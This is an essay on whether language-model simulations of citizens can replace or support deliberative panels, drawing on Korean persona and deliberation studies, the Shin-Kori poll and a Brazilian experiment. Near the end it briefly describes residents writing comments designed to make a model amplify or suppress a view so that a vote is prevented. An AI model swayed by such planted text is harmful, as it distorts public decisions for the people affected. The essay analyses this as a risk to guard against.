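Simulating a public was meant to reduce the query cost. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A chatbot faces millions of questions and needs at least a provisional answer within minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* adds that an AI might want such a debate several times in one conversation. Leike estimated that a dollar already bought tens of hours of simulated discussion in 2023.

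Leike wanted people to keep making the important decisions. In one version of the idea, each ChatGPT reply has an objection button that starts a simulated mini-public. If the simulated members reject the reply, the case can go to human reviewers. This is deferral in two stages, with a cheaper simulation used to screen cases before human review.

Astral Codex Ten objects that the method could tie the future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025, and that companies might handpick those people. In response to the first objection, Leike proposes recording new deliberations as values change. The second is harder to answer because whoever chooses the participants and their backgrounds influences every later verdict.

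Some scholars of deliberation want simulations to support real panels rather than replace them. A trainee facilitator could practise on a simulated group that reacts to each intervention. In an epidemic, a health official could simulate a debate about travel bans within minutes, then ask the affected communities to comment on it over the next three days. A college class whose students all think alike could hear from a simulated opponent. These uses mostly need plausible arguments, whereas predicting a verdict requires the simulation to reproduce the real public's opinions in the right proportions.

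### Three ways to build a stand-in

The quickest method is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a 63-year-old woman in Busan who left school at 18, and have the model answer as that person. Researchers call these descriptions personas. The model has no answers from the person described, who usually doesn't exist.

The second method fits a model to real people's answers. Jury learning did this with ratings of toxic comments, and Leike's proposal would do it with recorded deliberations.

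The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, uses prediction to help real people agree. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, which the members then see and can criticise. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, describes an earlier system of this kind.

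Suppose the model predicts these rankings of three draft statements by five people:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Counting only first choices would put B last. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins under a rule that compares the statements in pairs.

Of the three designs, this one relies least on prediction, because the model has just been given each member's views on the question itself, and if it predicts badly, the members can reject its draft. It also saves the least, because the town still has to convene the group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists summarising contributions as another way language models could support such groups.

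### Personas and the Korean public

The most thorough test of personas is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), by Jang, Min and colleagues, most of whom work at KAIST, a South Korean university. They had 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. Two national surveys had already asked thousands of Koreans about the same issues.

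The table shows the percentage who preferred the first position. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures from the six language models in the study.

| First position, and the alternative | Public | GPT-6-sol | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 69–100 |
| Stricter penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 1–43 |
| Flood and heat defences before renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 81–100 |
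| Solar and wind technology before recycling | 51 | 12 | 12–71 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 80–100 |
| Childcare before changes to the curriculum | 58 | 79 | 43–92 |
| Tax breaks for families before cash | 56 | 11 | 2–11 |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes for families | 53 | 98 | 16–100 |

When Jang and colleagues compared the answers group by group, GPT-6-sol's personas were off by 29 percentage points on average. The personas also did not reliably show which groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. For example, personas aged 60 and over supported stricter environmental penalties the least, at 32%, but survey respondents of that age supported them slightly more than those under 30.

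Among the 39 comparisons in which the real groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas got the direction right 14 times and wrong 19 times, so the difficulty of detecting small differences does not fully explain these errors.

The personas also lacked the variety of real individuals. Jang and colleagues gave them three of the original environmental questions, each with eight or nine options, and asked for a first and second choice. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4–8% of the time, while two personas matched on those traits did so about 46% of the time. Adding more personas can't fix this.

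Making personas more detailed than basic demographics did not help. With no persona at all, GPT-6-sol was 41 points from the public, averaged by question. Adding sex, age, education and region cut this to 30 points, and adding a whole life story left it at 31. The other five models were between 23 and 31 points away, and the much older GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as GPT-6-sol. A similar test with American personas gave a gap of 33 points. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the models were small, so a stronger model that reasons first might do better. But the lack of progress between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6-sol is a reason not to assume so.

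### Agents that change their minds alone

Jang and colleagues next had the personas deliberate. Six agents, three on each side of a question, spoke in turn for three rounds and could read everything said so far. Each agent gave its position in a private survey before the discussion and after each round.

The discussions looked convincing. Agents responded to one another more as the rounds went on, nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and mostly offered reasons for both sides. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position.

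The researchers then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent could see only its own earlier contributions. The groups ended with nearly the same views as they had after debating. On whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 of the six agents favoured the environment in both versions. In five of the six models, the average difference across questions was too small to matter. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore happened even when agents could not see one another's arguments.

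The agents did influence one another somewhat. Within individual groups, the results of debate and monologue differed by about a third of an agent more than the results of two runs of the same monologue, mainly on the one question that divided the personas. The result doesn't prove that the agents deliberate differently from humans, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone, and the study had no group of people writing monologues for comparison. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on nearly every measure of discussion quality as groups in which some did, so nobody can judge a simulated deliberation by reading the transcript.

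A small change to the instructions could also stop almost all of the movement. When a single line in the first round reminded each agent which side it had chosen, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that switched fell from 48% to zero. If a town used this method, whether its simulated panel members changed sides would depend on one sentence in the instructions.

### Shin-Kori, real and simulated

In South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll, a panel of 471 people considered whether to resume building the two Shin-Kori reactors or halt the project for good. Organisers surveyed them before they received any information, after they studied the arguments, and after a three-day session. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming went from 57.0% to 59.3% to 59.2%.

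Those figures stayed stable even though the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The members who made up their minds split in roughly the same way as those who already had an opinion.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real responses to the first survey, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both cases and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favored resuming among those who chose a side.

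| | Before information | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

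All six models ended the debate with a majority for halting, although GPT-4.1-mini was close to a tie. A government that relied on any of them would have expected the opposite of its citizens' verdict. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were close to the panel after the reading stage, but by then their support for resuming had fallen while the panel's had risen.

The models could have reproduced the real panel's recommendation from their training data, because all six gave it correctly when the researchers asked for it directly. Giving the reactors a fictional name moved no model's result more than 2 points closer to the real one, and it moved three models' results further away.

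Another experiment may explain part of the failure. Each agent read an argument against its own position, either unlabelled or labelled with a source. GPT-6-sol agents changed sides 75% of the time when the argument had no label, 93% when it was labelled as their own last contribution, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Agents that discount an argument because it comes from another participant are poorly suited to simulating an assembly.

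The test put the models at one disadvantage, because the real panel had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators over three days, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. This difference can't account for the results in the first column, since neither the people nor the agents had received any information at that stage.

The agents were much better than the personas in the first test at ranking groups by their support. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the agents identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. Unlike the earlier personas, the agents had profiles that included the party each person supported, and nuclear power may divide Koreans along party lines more clearly than recycling does. But their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points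 on average.

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation may be more useful for bringing out arguments than for predicting opinions. They could not test this because their surveys recorded positions but not reasons, and few others have tested it. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion*, reviewed 53 studies of simulated people and found that only 11 included any free text. They argue that fixed options can hide minority views and the reasoning behind an answer.

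### Models that have seen real answers

Fitting a model to people's real choices has worked better. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) draws on an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and tested them on the rest.

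The six models predicted individual choices more accurately than assuming that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. Adding a model's predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. All six were small or early models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3 8B, so their advantage over the Korean personas did not come from greater capability.

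The main difference is the information the models had. A persona contains a few facts about a person, from which the model must infer what such a person thinks. In Brazil, the models had learned from the participants' own choices between related policies. A voter's preference between two kinds of public spending reveals a good deal about their view of a third. In jury learning, too, information about individual raters reduced errors much more than information about their demographic groups did.

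The Brazilian test was also easier, since a model can beat a rule based on party lines and still be wrong about many people. The model estimated the preferences of the experiment's volunteers, not of all Brazilians. It predicted people's immediate choices, made without study or discussion, so the test offers no evidence about simulated deliberation.

Even in the Shin-Kori test, the final figures from all six models moved closer to the panel's when the researchers told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey. Five models ended with a majority for resuming. But the improvement came mostly from agents repeating the answers they were given. When the real person's answer conflicted with the agent's own view after reading, the agent ended on the person's side at least 88% of the time.

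### Correcting a simulation with a few real answers

A town can use real answers more systematically by measuring how wrong its simulation is and subtracting the error. It simulates an answer for every resident, then asks a random sample of residents the same question. The corrected estimate is

average simulated answer for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the sample.

Suppose 70% of simulated residents support closing a street. The town asks 100 real residents, and 52 are in favour. The simulation had predicted 68 of those same 100, so it overstated support in the sample by 16 points. The corrected estimate is therefore 70 − 16 = 54%. If the sample is random, this correction removes any overall bias in the simulation, even one as large as 29 points.

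Whether the simulation adds anything depends on how much the gap varies from person to person. In an evenly divided town, yes-or-no answers have a variance of 0.25, so an ordinary poll of n people has a variance of 0.25/n. If the town simulates many more people than it asks, the corrected estimate has a variance of about v/n, where v is the variance of the gap. Its n real answers are then about as informative as n × 0.25/v answers in an ordinary poll. If v is 0.09, asking 100 people and correcting the simulation is about as informative as an ordinary poll of 278.

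If the simulation's mistakes fall equally in both directions, v is simply the share of residents it gets wrong:

| Residents it gets wrong | Variance of the gap | What 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 16% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 63 |

To get the benefit in the first row, the simulation has to be correct for 91% of residents. If it is correct for 75%, the town gains nothing, and if it is correct for only 60%, the town would do better to ignore it. The town can avoid that loss by giving the simulated answers less weight. At 75% accuracy, giving each simulated answer half weight makes 100 real answers worth about 133.

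A simulation in which everyone gives the same answer cannot make a poll more precise, however realistic it sounds. If every simulated resident says yes, the gap between real and simulated answers varies exactly as much as the real answers do, and the corrected estimate is the same as the ordinary poll's. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas gave the same answer on whether flexible work should come before higher parental-leave pay, so they could not have improved the precision of a poll of real Koreans on that question.

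When the correction works, it helps most on close questions. If 55% of a town supports a closure, a poll of 100 people gets the majority wrong about 16% of the time, counting each tie as half an error. If the correction gives that poll the precision of 278 answers, the error rate falls to about 5%.

The correction can't remove a bias in the real answers. If supporters of the closure are more willing to respond, the corrected figure overstates support, just as the poll does. The correction also applies only to what individuals say now. To correct a simulated deliberation the same way, the town would need verdicts from several real panels instead of answers from 100 residents, and each verdict takes months.

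### Using a simulation to decide when to ask

A more modest plan is to use the simulation only to decide whether to convene people. If it gives one verdict a high enough probability, the system acts on that prediction. Otherwise, a real panel meets. The panel settles every doubtful question, so the simulation has to identify those questions but doesn't have to predict their verdicts correctly.

Under Chow's rule, if convening a panel is a tenth as bad as a wrong verdict, the system should decide alone when it is at least 90% sure. This is safe only if its probabilities are calibrated at the top of the range. Errors there are the most harmful because no panel meets and the errors go unnoticed.

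If 97% of personas favour a policy, that is a forecast of the share of people who will support it, not a 97% probability that the majority will. That probability depends on how far such forecasts usually miss, and the Korean survey test gives a rough idea of it. The six models answered eight questions each, which makes 48 forecasts of what the majority of the public would prefer. In 22 of them, about 90% or more of the personas agreed, but the public's majority was on the same side in only 15 of those 22 (68%). In the other 26, it was on the same side in 13.

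A system that treated 90% agreement among personas as safe would therefore have made seven errors in 22 decisions, when its threshold should have produced about two. The figures are imprecise because they come from only eight different questions, and they concern survey majorities rather than panels' verdicts, but they still fall far short of what the plan requires.

Checking one model against another would not have caught the worst case. In all six models, at least 89% of the personas preferred helping families with cash rather than tax breaks, while 56% of survey respondents preferred tax breaks. The models probably learned from similar text, so they can make the same errors, as voters can when they have all read the same misleading report.

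Leike suggested rerunning a simulated mini-public with different members to see whether the verdict changes. As with simulated juries, however, agreement between runs can be misleading. Jang and colleagues started some groups with all six agents on one side, some with all six on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together wherever they started, because they moved toward the model's own leaning. Those verdicts look robust by Leike's test, but on five of the seven questions the real public's opinion lay outside the range where the groups finished.

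Checking calibration would be expensive because it requires real panels. If 29 panels in a row confirmed the system's confident predictions, the town could be 95% sure that the error rate was below about 10%, but 29 panels would cost nearly £1.5 million at around £50,000 each. A system that understood the town perfectly might still fail, because panels drawn by lot sometimes reach an unusual verdict. If one in ten did so, the system would match 29 in a row only about 5% of the time. The town would also have to repeat the test after changing models, since the six models disagreed by as much as 84 points on a single question.

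Polls would be a much cheaper way to check a system that predicts current opinion, but they couldn't check one that predicts what a panel would decide after studying the question.

Residents might also try to manipulate the simulation's result. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks on AI-assisted deliberation in which someone writes text to make a language model amplify one view or suppress another. If a simulation based on residents' comments determined whether to hold a vote, a group that expected to lose could try to prevent the vote by writing comments that make the answer look settled.

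A town that can afford three panels a year only needs to rank its questions by how uncertain they are, which is easier than estimating accurate probabilities. The Korean data are slightly more encouraging about ranking. If each model had picked the four of the eight questions on which its personas were most evenly divided, four of the six models would have found three of the four that most divided the public, and the other two models would have found two. Picking at random finds two on average. Eight questions provide only weak evidence, but a ranking could be tested on fifty with ordinary polls.

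Even a fairly good ranking would keep missing questions on which the model strongly favors one answer, as with tax breaks and cash. The town could guard against this by giving two of its three panels questions from the top of the ranking and the third a question drawn at random from the rest.
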